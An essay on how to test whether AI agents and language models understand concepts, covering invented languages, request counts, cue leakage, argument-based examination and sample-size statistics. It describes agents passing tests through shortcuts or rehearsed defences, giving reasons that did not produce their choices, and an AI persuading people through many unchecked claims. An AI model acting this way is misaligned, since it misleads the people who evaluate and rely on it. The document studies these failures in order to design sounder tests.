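Park's argument begins with what people can learn from being told things. Someone who tries cola and likes it will drink it again, but someone who has only heard that cola is a dark, fizzy drink that tastes good may also choose it. Park defines human-level AI by this ability. For every feasible experience, there must be a description that changes the agent's behaviour exactly as the experience would.

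In symbols, let π be the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), and let U(π, x) be its policy after it takes in x. The definition requires that for every experience e there is a description d for which U(π, d) = U(π, e).

Park distinguishes this from passing on news. If one dolphin could tell another that there was a shark over the reef, the second might stay away, but only because dolphins already avoid sharks. If the second dolphin heard that a fish with a shiny string had hurt another dolphin, and avoided bait from then on, it would have learnt a new rule from that dolphin's experience.

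The teacher could test the agent's understanding of the invented language by telling it that the green jug leaks, although the agent has never used that jug. If the agent then avoids the jug when carrying water but will use it to hold stones, it has drawn a sensible conclusion from the sentence. It can't have learnt this from rewards because it has never received one for anything involving the jug.

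Park calls his bolder claim a theorem and offers a "proof by induction". In mathematics, a proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the first case, and that if it is true of one case it is also true of the next, so it is true of every case. Park supposes that an agent has learnt a description of one experience without relying on any language it already had. He concludes that the agent can go on to new experiences until it has a description for any experience.

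The induction doesn't work, because Park assumes the step from one case to the next instead of proving it. An agent with room for only fifty words would stop after the fiftieth. An agent with unlimited memory might keep learning names for visible objects forever, but never learn "not", "yesterday" or "same job", because it can't represent what they mean. Both agents would have learnt part of a language, but arguably a dog that knows "sit" and "walk" has too. Park could reply that the dog's words don't convey experiences, but then the theorem would have to specify which parts of a language count.

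The definition has problems too. Park admits that the possible experiences are unbounded, so no tester could check them all. Requiring a description to have exactly the same effect as the experience also seems too strict. A child who has burnt a hand on a stove is probably more careful than one who has only heard that stoves are hot. If so, people don't meet this definition of human-level intelligence.

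Park's best support for the step is that babies begin with single words, such as "water", and soon add many more. But babies have human brains, so this evidence may not apply to a machine that has learnt the same first words by other means.

A tester can measure the step instead of assuming it. The teacher would introduce new kinds of words in stages, starting with objects and moving on to properties, then "not" and "every", then "same", and count how many lessons each stage took. If the later stages were no harder for the agent than the earlier ones, the tester could reasonably predict, though not yet know, that it would manage the next. A test of understanding doesn't need Park's theorem, because showing that an agent understands "same job" in a simulated room requires only a language for asking about jobs in that room.

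### The words that abstract requests need

A language of names and commands would be enough for "bring the mug". Asking for something that does the same job but looks different also requires words for comparison and purpose. To give definitions or correct mistakes, the agent and the teacher need words for talking about words. The agent also needs words for "if" and "because" to defend its choices.

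An agent may not learn the abstract meanings of such words just because they are in its vocabulary. In a badly designed world, a simpler meaning for each word can work just as well.

| Kind of word | Example request | How a small world can make the word trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Bring a cup that is not red" | All cups are red or blue, so "not red" just means "blue" |
| Quantifier | "Put every cup in a box" | There is only ever one cup, so "every cup" and "a cup" lead to the same action |
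| Sameness and difference | "Bring something the same shape as this" | Things of the same shape always have the same colour, so the agent can match colours |
| Purpose | "Bring something for carrying water" | Only mugs carry water, so the phrase is just a longer name for a mug |
| Words about words | "Is 'pek' the right word for this?" | The teacher asks only when the word is wrong, so "no" is always right |

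The designers can prevent each of these. They can add cups of several colours, vary how many there are, and give some objects of the same shape different colours. Purpose takes the most work because the world needs at least simple physics. If water runs out through holes, a mug with a hole in it no longer works as a mug, even if it looks the same from the side. An agent that had learnt purposes as fixed labels would still bring it.

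Negation and quantifiers also have to work together. Suppose there are three boxes and only one has a stone in it. "Not every box is empty" is true, but "no box is empty" is false. An agent that had only learnt to react to the individual words "not", "no" and "empty" might treat these two sentences as the same.

The lessons also have to leave something for the agent to work out. The teacher might use "same" only for colour, shape and size ("the same colour as this"), and teach "job" separately by asking what objects are for. "Same job" would then first appear in the test. An agent that understood it would have combined two ideas in a way nobody had shown it. If the lessons included many requests for things with the same job, a correct response to another one would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

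Park cites research suggesting that infants begin by learning a lot about a few things, and he criticises earlier simulated environments for combining large vocabularies with shallow interaction. Both points suggest teaching an agent perhaps thirty words thoroughly rather than three hundred superficially.

### Counting the possible requests

Thirty words can produce more requests than a teacher could reasonably go through. Take requests of the form "quantifier property object, relation, quantifier property object", such as "every red cup, beside, some blue box". Suppose the language has 4 quantifiers, 8 properties, 12 object words and 5 relations, as well as a word that negates the whole request. The calculation is:

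- There are 4 × 8 × 12 = 384 phrases like "every red cup".
- A request contains two of these, which gives 384 × 384 = 147,456 pairs.
- Any of the 5 relations can link them, which gives 737,280 requests.
- Each request can be negated or not, which gives 1,474,560.

If the agent trains on 5,000 of these requests, it will have seen about 0.34% of them, so almost every request the tester draws at random will be new to it.

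The number of requests alone ruled out a lookup table for Levesque's book of sums, but it does not here, because 1.5 million stored answers would fit easily on a phone. The right action also depends on what is in the room. If there are ten numbered places, each holding one object with one of the eight properties, the room can have 96^10, or about 7 × 10^19, arrangements. A table for every request in every arrangement would need about 10^26 entries. More importantly, the agent could not have got such a table from its lessons, which covered only 5,000 requests.

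The figure of 0.34% also makes the other requests look newer than they are. In 5,000 requests chosen at random, each of the 384 phrases would appear about 13 times in the first position and 13 in the second. The agent would almost certainly have met "every red cup" and "some blue box" many times, and only the combination would be new. It might have learnt each phrase as a unit, without separating "red" from "cup".

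A tester can check for this by keeping some word pairs out of the lessons. There are 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of a property and an object. If the teacher never uses 12 of them, such as "red cup", the agent can still learn "red" from red boxes and "cup" from blue cups. 345,600 requests then contain at least one pair the agent has never met. Success on these would be much better evidence that the agent had learnt what each word means.

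Some requests also mean the same as others. If the quantifiers are "every", "some", "no" and "exactly two", denying that some red cup is beside a blue box means the same as stating that no red cup is beside a blue box. At least a quarter of the 1,474,560 requests repeat another in this way. The tester can use these repeats to check understanding, because an agent that understands the words should accept the same arrangements of objects for both versions, even if it has met only one of them.

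None of these 1.5 million requests is abstract in the way the request about the mug is. An agent could get them all right by recognising colours, shapes and positions and following the grammar. This would show that it could apply those words to new cases, but not that it understood what cups are for. To test that, the teacher has to go beyond requests of this kind. For example, it could tell the agent that every cup is in the green box, then ask for a cup when none is visible. An agent that makes the inference will open the green box. The teacher could also call a brick a cup and see whether the agent objects.

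### Passing without the concepts

An agent that can't copy answers from human writing may still get them from its teacher. Park objects to environments that reward agents for pointing at or walking to what a teacher names. He wants rewards to be among the things language describes, as in saying a drink "tasted good", and thinks this becomes confusing if the same reward also teaches the agent which drink the words refer to.

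Park is developing a simulated environment called SEDRo, in which an artificial infant learns from a caregiver. When the infant is thirsty, a pre-programmed instinct makes it cry. The caregiver brings water and says "Water!", and the infant can connect the word with what it sees, what it does and the relief of drinking. It receives no separate reward for getting the word right.

Rewards during the test can reveal even more. If the agent gets a reward whenever it brings the right object, it can try all four objects and succeed by the fourth attempt without understanding the request. The tester should therefore count only first attempts and give no rewards until the test is over.

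The teacher might also give unintended cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by his questioners. To prevent this, Vera and colleagues want judges and their helpers to work independently. A simulated caregiver might turn its head towards the right object, or the program that sets out the room might always put that object in last. The designers should place objects at random and keep the answer from the program that talks to the agent. They can also check for cues by replacing the important words with nonsense. If the agent still brings the right object more often than chance, it is relying on something other than the request.

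Agents can communicate successfully without the concepts that people see in their exchanges. In *Multi Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of Natural Language* (2017), simple networks learnt to play a game in which one agent saw two images and sent a symbol to tell another which one to choose. Researchers at Facebook later used the same kind of game and found that agents could agree on symbols by comparing low-level features of the images, without working out that a Boston terrier and a Chihuahua are both dogs. The agents even reached agreement about patterns of visual noise that contained no objects.

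The mug request has some protection against this, because the right object is meant to look different, but the protection depends on how the designers vary the objects. If everything that carries water in the simulation has a dark circle at the top, the agent could look for dark circles and ignore what objects do. The designers could test for this with a mug that has a lid, a painted circle on a solid block, and containers in shapes that never appeared in the lessons.

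### Small worlds and weak learners

A test in a simple world may not give the agent any reason to think. The forum post *Free agents* describes an imaginary environment where reasoning works no better than following a few built-in rules, and suggests that an agent there would probably never learn to reason. If the mug is always within reach, the agent never has to consider what else could carry water. The lessons should therefore include problems in which the usual object is missing, broken or locked away.

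Mikolov and colleagues discuss a related objection that an agent trained in an artificial "blocks world" may learn to deal only with the tidy conditions its designers created. They reply that their world is meant to teach a machine how to learn, much as school exercises prepare children for arithmetic outside school. This hope is reasonable but needs testing. A tester could move the agent to a second room with new objects and slightly different physics, and count how many lessons it needed there.

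Vera and colleagues propose another good test, which is to repeat the whole learning process in a second language. An agent that already has the concept of doing the same job should need only the new words for it, so it should learn the second language in far fewer lessons than the first. If it needs just as many, it may have learnt to react to certain sentences without forming a concept it can use elsewhere. The two languages should have different word orders, because otherwise the agent might just swap one word for another. *Testing "True" Language Understanding in LLMs* suggests having a language model translate between two artificial languages without ever seeing a translation, and an agent taught both languages could attempt the same task.

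A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. The most capable systems today learnt from vast amounts of human writing, and an agent trained without any would probably be much weaker. If it never learnt "same job", the reason might only be that its learning method was poor or that 5,000 lessons were too few. Its failure would be weak evidence about whether machines in general can understand the concept.

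When an agent fails, comparing it with other learners can narrow down the reason. If people succeed after the same lessons, the lessons are enough to teach the word to someone who already has the concept, but the agent has to learn the concept too. Language models could be another comparison. Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on them can learn a newly constructed language from interactive feedback in *Talking with Oompa Loompas*.

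The tester can also watch what the agent does when nobody has asked it for anything. Suppose the mug is missing and the plant needs water. If the agent picks up the bowl unprompted but brings the brick when the teacher asks for something that does the same job, it has some practical grasp of what the bowl can do. It hasn't learned how the teacher's words relate to that, and more lessons on "same" and "job" might fix the problem.

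## Judging understanding by explanation and argument

When the agent brings the blue bowl instead of the red mug, the teacher can ask why. The choice alone doesn't show whether the agent knows that both objects can carry water, looks for dark circles, or made a lucky guess. In an argument, the agent has to give a reason, work out what follows from it, answer objections it couldn't foresee, and withdraw any claim it can't defend.

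In a classroom, asking for an explanation can quickly expose a misunderstanding. Suppose a pupil correctly says that 91 isn't prime, but her reason is that no number ending in 1 is prime. A teacher who marked only the answer would miss the mistake. A teacher who hears the reason can ask about 11. The pupil then has to either deny that 11 is prime or give up her rule and find another reason for her answer about 91.

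### What a claim commits a speaker to

The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his theory of concepts on the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, holds that understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it. A pupil who claims that 97 is prime is entitled to do so once she has checked that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. Her claim commits her to saying that nobody can arrange 97 chairs in several equal rows of two or more, and she can't also say that 97 is a multiple of 7.

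Brandom contrasts this with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may never be wrong, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over, so in his view it doesn't have the concept. He also imagines a wand that lights up when it points at anything "grivey". Its owner finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and microphones aren't. She can apply the word perfectly without knowing what she has found out, because nothing follows from being grivey.

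An agent that brings a container whenever it hears the word for one may, like a parrot, be responding correctly without understanding the concept. A teacher can find out by asking about consequences, such as whether a container still works with a hole in the bottom.

Claims that people make in the same circumstances can also differ in their consequences. Brandom's example is "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone in a position to say one can usually say the other, but only the first implies that lightning isn't about to strike the speaker. A test that checked only the circumstances in which an agent used each sentence would miss this difference.

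*Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* states the strongest version of this view, which is that the content of a concept is simply its role in reasoning. A tester can use the method without accepting this. But nobody knows all the consequences of a claim (mathematicians are still discovering facts about primes), so the tester has to decide which consequences the agent should know.

It is disputed whether a language model can give reasons in Brandom's sense, in which a speaker who gives a reason is bound by it and has to repair or withdraw it when it conflicts with something else. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examines Claude Sonnet's answer to a question about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is giving reasons or only producing text that looks like reasons. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that sophisticated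 behaviour can't establish that a model gives reasons in this sense, because current models lack the standing of someone who has commitments.

A tester can check whether an agent repairs or withdraws its claims when it should. How people treat the agent probably partly determines whether it is also responsible for those claims, as a person is for a promise. The working definition of understanding requires only the behaviour. Brandom also separates the use of concepts from sentience, which people share with many animals that have no language, so his standard for understanding doesn't require an agent to feel anything.

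### Teaching it back

Gordon Pask, who developed a theory of learning as conversation, used a method he called "teachback", in which one person teaches another what they have learned, according to SUNY Cortland's *Conversation Theory*. Communication Theory's *Conversation Theory* adds that answers learnt by rote don't count, and that learners have to apply what they know to an unfamiliar situation, in a concrete way that doesn't depend on words.

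Doctors and nurses use a similar method to check that patients have understood their instructions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises them to let patients look at a leaflet but make sure they explain it in their own words. It also recommends asking patients to show how they will take a medicine, because many who state the dose correctly make mistakes when they demonstrate it. A tester who asks an agent to explain a concept should likewise ask it to use the concept, since an agent can define a term correctly and still misuse it.

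### A defence that fails at the third challenge

The agent that brought the bowl may never have worked out what "the same job" means. It may have learnt only to bring the bowl when someone holds up the mug, and to defend that choice by saying that the bowl carries water.

The teacher first asks the agent why it didn't bring the brick. The agent correctly replies that the bowl carries water and the brick doesn't. The teacher then objects that the bowl has no handle, and the agent replies that it still carries water, which is also a good answer. Finally, the teacher fills the mug with sand, uses it to hold a door open, and asks what would do the same job now. The agent again chooses the bowl because it carries water, though that is irrelevant to holding a door open.

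An agent that understood the request would switch to the brick, since the mug is now being used to hold the door and an empty bowl is too light for that. It could keep its first reply, because the brick still can't carry water, and would only have to withdraw the claim that the bowl does the same job as the mug. The rehearsed defence worked against the first two challenges because the same sentence happened to answer both.

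One such failure could be a slip, so the teacher should try other changes, such as using the mug to draw circles or to trap a spider. The teacher should also raise some bad objections, because otherwise an agent could pass by giving in whenever anyone disagreed with it. For example, if the teacher says the bowl can't water the plant because the bowl is blue, the agent should stand by its choice.

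To test whether an agent can tell good objections from bad ones, the teacher could toss a coin before each of ten challenges to decide which kind to raise. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding correctly to all ten.

### Scope, passing grade and ridiculous answers

The teacher also needs to know how many questions are enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a way to calculate this. They define understanding only by how well an agent answers questions, regardless of what happens inside it. Their definition begins with a scope, because understanding is always of a particular subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism, or Buddhism. The scope is a set of questions and the probability that the tester will ask each one. It should include natural rewordings, so that an agent can't pass by learning only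 one wording of each question.

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. The agent's average over the whole scope has to reach a passing grade, such as 0.7. A score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous, and such answers have to be very rare, perhaps fewer than 1 in 1,000. In symbols, if S(q) is the score of the agent's answer to a randomly drawn question q, PG the passing grade and RID the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, the agent understands the scope if

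E[S(q)] ≥ PG and P(S(q) = 0) ≤ RID.

The separate limit on ridiculous answers rules out an agent that explains primes well nine times out of ten and then says that 4 is prime because nothing divides it except 1 and 4. The limit still allows for human slips, so a mathematician who once carelessly calls 91 prime passes. Under the formal definition behind the Potemkin study, that one mistake would mean she doesn't understand the concept.

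"I don't know" can get a high or a low score, depending on the question. It would be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1, but a good one to a question that Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe asking ChatGPT. Event B happened during event A, and event C started after A did and ended before B ended. Which started first, B or C? If A lasted from one o'clock to ten and B from four to eight, C could have lasted from two to seven or from five to seven, so nobody can tell. ChatGPT gave wrong answers and bogus explanations for them. The question shows why a test should reward an agent for recognising when it can't know, though ChatGPT's failure dates from November 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

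The weak point is the scoring, because someone has to decide what counts as ridiculous. Two teachers who would rarely disagree about whether 4 is prime may disagree about an odd answer concerning justice.

### How many questions are enough

No tester can ask every question in a large scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham draw questions at random and use the answers to estimate how the agent would do on the rest. If the passing grade is 0.7, an agent that averages 0.9 on 100 random questions passes, because the tester can be 95% confident that its true average is at least 0.81. With the same average on only 10 questions, that lower bound falls to 0.55, so the tester would have to ask more.

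Ridiculous answers require much longer tests, even if the agent never gives one. Suppose it gives them at a rate r. The chance of a sensible answer to one random question is 1 − r, and the chance of n sensible answers in a row is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the tester needs enough questions to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

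For a rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299 questions. For 0.1%, it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. To show that the rate is below 1% even if the agent gives one ridiculous answer, the tester has to plan in advance for 473 questions.

An agent that gives ridiculous answers at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 questions without giving one, which is where the 95% comes from. The chance that an agent that passes is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

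A 1% limit on ridiculous answers may still be too generous, because an agent at that limit would have only about a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without giving one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also consider a limit strict enough to raise that chance to 95%. Showing that an agent meets it takes just under 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous. Their rule of thumb is to test for ridiculous answers with 10,000 questions, which would cost $100,000 if people marked the answers for $10 each.

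Random questions can also miss a weakness that affects only a small part of the scope. Suppose an agent gives a ridiculous answer whenever a question contains "not every", and these questions make up 0.5% of the scope. A test of 299 random questions would have about a 22% chance of including none of them. A tester who suspected the weakness could find it with a single question, but the calculation holds only for questions chosen at random. A good test would therefore include both kinds of question and report their results separately.

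The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, but challenges within one argument are related. If an agent has a good defence of the bowl, it may find thirty objections to it all easy, so ten conversations with thirty challenges each don't amount to 300 independent questions. To use the formula, the tester could start a new conversation for each draw, pick a claim and a series of objections at random, and count the whole conversation as one question.

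### What an explanation can save

An explanation can shorten the test if it covers many questions. If an agent explains how to multiply any two numbers, and really uses that method, the tester doesn't have to ask about thousands of products. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the agent has given a sound procedure for multiplication, the tester can ask only about literature.

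A rate of ridiculous answers below 2% in literature is enough to keep the overall rate below 1%, because the agent gives none in the other half of the scope. The tester therefore needs 149 answers with no ridiculous ones among them, instead of 299. The more of the scope the explanation covers, the fewer answers the tester needs.

| Share of the scope that a sound explanation covers | Clean answers needed for a rate below 1% | Clean answers needed for a rate below 0.1% |
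|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 2,995 |
| Half | 149 | 1,497 |
| Nine-tenths | 29 | 299 |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that an explanation can replace many test questions only if the agent used the procedure it described and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Even people may not meet the second condition. Many adults can explain long multiplication but would make mistakes multiplying two twelve-digit numbers.

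The explanation also has to be a definite procedure, such as code, an equation or a table. An explanation like "I considered the numbers carefully" fails because nobody could use it to work out how the agent would answer another question.

A tester who doesn't trust the agent can sample questions that its explanation covers and compare its answers with those the explained procedure gives. A thorough check takes about as many questions as the explanation was supposed to save, but a computer can easily run the procedure and compare the answers, so the tester still avoids most of the human marking. If the answers differ, the tester also learns that the explanation was false or that the agent can't follow it.

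### Examining the person the agent has taught

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different use of exams in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. He wanted an AI to give a person real understanding of what it knows, not just true statements. An AI might truthfully report that a plan would reduce cancer, for example, without mentioning that it would do so by killing everyone. In Armstrong's proposal, the AI teaches a person, who then answers one question drawn at random from a very large set. The AI isn't told the question in advance and is rewarded if the person answers correctly.

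This test fails when there are few possible questions. If the exam is to say whether a number is prime, and the number is always one of the same twenty, the AI can tell the person which of the twenty are prime, and the person can pass without knowing what a prime is. If the number can be any whole number below 10,000, the person would have to memorise 1,229 primes, which is much harder than learning to try dividing by the 25 primes below 100.

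Armstrong accepts that an AI could in theory teach someone billions of answers by rote, but he relies on the limits of human memory to prevent this. One commenter objected that the AI might find a compressed list of answers that was easy to memorise but unrelated to understanding. Armstrong replied that a person would have to use the list in their head, and that understanding helps people do such things. This is plausible for primes, where the shortest thing to memorise is close to the concept itself, but less plausible if the questions have an accidental pattern that the AI can teach as a trick.

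The test also needs a balance of answers, because about 88% of the numbers below 10,000 aren't prime, and a person who assumed that none of them were would usually be right. Armstrong suggests including the opposite of every question, so that half the answers are "yes". That stops someone who always says "no" from scoring well, but someone who assumes that no number is prime will also say "yes" to "Is 91 not prime?" and still score 88%. Armstrong's other condition, that each question should be close to 50–50 before the lesson, deals with this better. The examiner could meet it by choosing as many primes as non-primes and leaving out the even numbers.

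Armstrong was testing what the person had understood. For a tester who wants to know whether the AI understands, the person's exam result isn't enough. A good textbook can prepare someone for an exam on primes without understanding anything, and the AI could recite one. The examiner can make it harder to pass by reciting if pupils can ask questions and have different misconceptions. One might think that 1 is prime and another that all odd numbers are. An agent that gives both the same lecture hasn't noticed what either got wrong, so teaching can test the part of the working definition that concerns correcting misuse.

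### Arguments can be memorised too

A language model trained on people's written arguments, as well as their answers, could get through several rounds of argument with replies that other people worked out. For example, anyone who defends the claim that 1 isn't a prime number will hear the same few objections, and the replies are in textbooks and on websites.

The number of possible arguments gives some protection against stored replies, as the number of possible conversations does in a Turing test. If a teacher can choose from ten objections at each step, there are a million paths through six steps, and an agent with only stored replies could need a different one for each path. But it may need fewer, because the rehearsed agent with the bowl got through two steps with one sentence, and general phrases such as "that depends on the context" can fit almost any objection.

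The objections therefore have to depend on details that nobody could have known when the agent learnt its replies. The teacher can change the facts after the agent has committed to an answer, as with the mug that held the door, or ask for a prediction instead of another defence. An agent that claims a container works because of its shape should be able to predict which of three new objects will leak, and the teacher can check by filling them with water.

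An invented language makes such details easier to find, since no one has written arguments in it. But an agent might still learn a few patterns of argument from its lessons. If every lesson on "because" ended with the word for water, the agent might learn to finish every defence that way.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An agent can give a good reason for a choice without having used that reason to make it. An agent that picked the bowl by looking for a dark circle might say it chose the bowl because bowls carry water. Bowls do carry water, but that isn't why the agent chose it. Such an answer would also break the first assumption behind Leyton-Brown and Shoham's reduction in test questions, because the tester would credit the agent with a procedure it doesn't use.

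People do this too, for instance when they buy a car for its looks and then cite its fuel economy. Listeners usually find out by watching what the buyer does next. If the buyer turns down an ugly car that is more economical, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

A tester can treat an agent's stated reason as a prediction about its other choices. If the agent chose a bowl because it carries water, it should reject a bowl with a hole in it and accept a flask with a narrow neck. If it was looking for a dark circle, it may accept the bowl with the hole and reject the flask. The tester should choose objects for which the two explanations predict different choices.

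This shows whether the agent acts in line with the reason it gave. It doesn't show that the reason caused the original choice, because the agent may have started using that reason only when the teacher asked for one. For some purposes this doesn't matter. A pupil who guesses that 91 isn't prime, finds the factor 7 when the teacher asks why, and uses the same method on 119 understands primes, even though her first answer was a guess. It matters more if the tester wants to rely on answers that nobody will question, because an agent that works things out only when challenged may take shortcuts the rest of the time.

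The tester can reduce the risk by asking for reasons on only some questions, without telling the agent in advance which ones. If the agent does much worse when it isn't asked for reasons, its explanations are a poor guide to how it usually answers.

### When the judge can be won over

Someone has to decide who has argued well, and people can find an argument convincing for bad reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them. After the discussion, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with changes after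 a chat about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters later practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. When they tried again, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

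The AI seems to have won largely because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among the groups of persuaders, both human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more.

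The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel that they had learnt a lot from false claims as from true ones. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to judge understanding by argument, because an agent could impress a judge with many claims while understanding few of them.

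However, these participants were members of the public discussing policy questions, many of which have no agreed answer, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. A maths teacher listening to an argument about primes, by contrast, knows what is true and can check each step. The experiments show that being persuasive is poor evidence of understanding, but they didn't test how often a prepared examiner would be fooled.

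Limiting the length of replies would help by giving the examiner time to check each claim. It isn't enough alone, because the AI with human-length replies still changed people's minds about as much as the coached debaters did. The tester can also restrict the argument to checkable claims, such as whether 7 divides 91 or whether the flask leaks. Before the conversation, the tester can write down which facts would refute the agent's claim, then mark the agent on whether it withdrew the claim when those facts came up, rather than on how the examiner felt about the discussion.

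Judges can also work blind. One person questions the agent, and another reads the transcript without knowing whether the replies came from this agent, a different one or a person. A third could check the factual claims one at a time, in random order, without seeing the argument around them. This judge would be less likely to overlook a false claim because the writing is fluent, but might miss a conclusion that doesn't follow from true claims, so the second judge would have to check for that.

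The tester can check the judges by mixing in decoys, which are transcripts from agents known not to understand the concept, such as one that has memorised a list of defences. If the judges pass the decoys as often as the other transcripts, their verdicts can't show which agents understand. This check works best for concepts like "prime" or "the same job", where the tester can be sure that the decoy is wrong. A decoy for "justice" is much harder to build, because the judges may disagree about whether a transcript shows a misunderstanding or only an opinion they don't share.

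## Invented languages as a test for language models

An invented language is a weaker test of understanding for a language model than for an agent that learns its first language in a simulated room, because the model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing and the agent on none. Suppose a tester tells a model that "vip" means "is heavier than", that a mep vips a tov, and that a tov vips a ral. If the model concludes that a mep vips a ral, it can't be repeating a remembered sentence, because nobody had written it before. But its training text included countless English sentences that use the concept of being heavier and this form of argument.

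A model can acceptably rely on old concepts, as an English speaker does when learning French, because the working definition depends on whether an agent can apply a concept, not on where it learnt it. But the model may treat the invented language as a code and recall a stored answer, much as it could change "headphones" back to "dogs" in an altered logic problem. The tester therefore has to invent new questions too, or rules under which the usual answers are wrong.

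### Languages that are already on the web

Existing invented languages, such as Esperanto, are convenient for testing but can have the same problem as published exams. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains sentences in 21 of these languages, including Klingon from *Star Trek*, with English translations. Twelve language models translated up to 1,000 sentences per language in each direction. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how many short runs of characters and words each translation shared with a reference translation.

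The ten models that anyone can download did much better on languages whose creators had adapted words from natural languages. They averaged 35.2 when translating these into English, compared with 14.5 for languages with vocabularies made from scratch. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively.

An English speaker can guess much of the Interlingua for "All human beings are born free and equal", which begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal". The Kotava version, which begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf", is much harder to guess. A model may also recognise the sentence itself, which comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and is on the web in hundreds of languages.

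Two further checks support this explanation. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, those that appeared more often in one model's training data tended to get higher scores (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions). Languages made from scratch showed no such pattern. When Jeong and colleagues supplied dictionary entries, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved by 9.8 points on languages made from scratch but only 5.1 on the others, where it could already guess many of the words.

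The scores are a poor measure of understanding, because a translation with the wrong meaning can share nearly all its characters with the reference, as "the cat was unhappy" does with "the cat was happy". A good translation can also lose points for using different words from the reference. This may partly explain why the two commercial models scored 52.1 when writing Toki Pona but only 34.5 when translating it into English. Toki Pona has about 130 words, each with a wide range of meanings, so many different English sentences could be right.

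The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on eight languages with more than 20,000 sentence pairs each, and it improved on all of them. It started well and improved steadily on those with borrowed vocabularies. Its scores on Klingon and Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, stayed low at first and then rose steeply. Familiar-looking words therefore give a model a head start, but it can learn a language without them. A better test of understanding would remove this advantage by using a new language with unfamiliar words and giving the model their meanings.

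### Rules that go against habit

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues invented new languages to test language models. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and people now use it for the claim that language models only repeat patterns in text. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of this claim, in which simple patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything the models do.

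The prompts described each language in English and gave no sample translations or stories. Following the rules meant writing text that would be very unlikely in ordinary English. The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 70B (a base model, trained only to predict text) and Qwen3-32B, which ran both with and without "thinking" (working through the problem before answering). Counting Qwen3-32B's two modes separately, each of the five produced 50 outputs for each rule. Most rules came in three wordings, in case a model was sensitive to a particular phrase.

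The hardest language consists mostly of digits. The model had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence works like this:

| English | Parts | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Her | pronoun (3), female (5), possession (4) | 354 |
| mother's | male parent (7), female (5), possession (6) | 756 |
| cat | cat (8) | 8 |
| was happy | "to be" (9), past (5), positive emotion (!) | 95! |

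A zero replaces each space and a dash ends the sentence, so the answer is `354075608095!-`. The digit 5 marks both female words and the past tense. The second sentence is `3408607095#-`, in which `#` marks a negative emotion.

In another task, the model translated from one invented language into a second. The verb ending -qw marks the past in the first language but the future in the second, where the past ending is -jx. The word for "smiled" is "qtoqw" in the first, so a model that copied it would write that Mary's mother will smile. The right answer is "qtojx". The word order and the way of naming relatives also change. (The prompt did include one sample of the second language, the word for John's grandfather, which is made up of "he", "before", "before" and "John".)

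In a simpler pair of tasks, the model saw a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF and QJ. In one task, it had to write a story in English. In the other, it had to build the words of a new language from the listed pairs and write a story in that language. If models only echoed their prompts, the rare pairs should have been about equally common in both stories.

| Model | Rare pairs in the English story | Rare pairs in the new language | Similarity to the right answer in digits |
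|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking* | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.06 or less |
| Llama 3 70B* | 0% | 0.04% | 0 |

(All figures are medians. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. For models marked *, the story figures come from outputs that still included any comments or repeated instructions.)

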